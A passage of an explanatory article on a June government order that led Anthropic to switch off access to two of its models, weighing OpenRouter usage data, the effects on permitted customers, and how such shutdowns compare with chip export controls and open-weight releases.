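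Even if the June figure covers the whole month, only 18 days of the six months came after the order on 12 June. Dawn mentions two other explanations, the rising cost of closed models and the release of the open-weight GLM-5.2 at around the same time. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they may not represent businesses in general. The order may have strengthened a shift towards open models, but it can't have caused most of the fall. Weekly figures for May to August, including the period after Anthropic restored access, would be a much better test.

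Anthropic could obey the June order quickly because the models ran on computers it controlled. To restrict chips, the government had to deal with manufacturers, distributors and data centres in many countries, and its investigation of Megaspeed was still open after two years. A chip also keeps working after delivery, even if the sale was illegal.

The rapid shutdown seriously affected people the government had no reason to restrict. American customers lost access to both models along with everyone else, even though they were allowed to use them. A company that had checked its customers' nationalities in advance could have complied while cutting off fewer permitted users, but it would have had to collect personal information from millions of people.

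Turning off a closed model also doesn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or answers that a rival has already collected. The chip controls work more slowly and some chips get past them, but they can affect how often a foreign developer can train a new flagship model. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. In that case, the most capable Chinese models might also become services that their developers can switch off.
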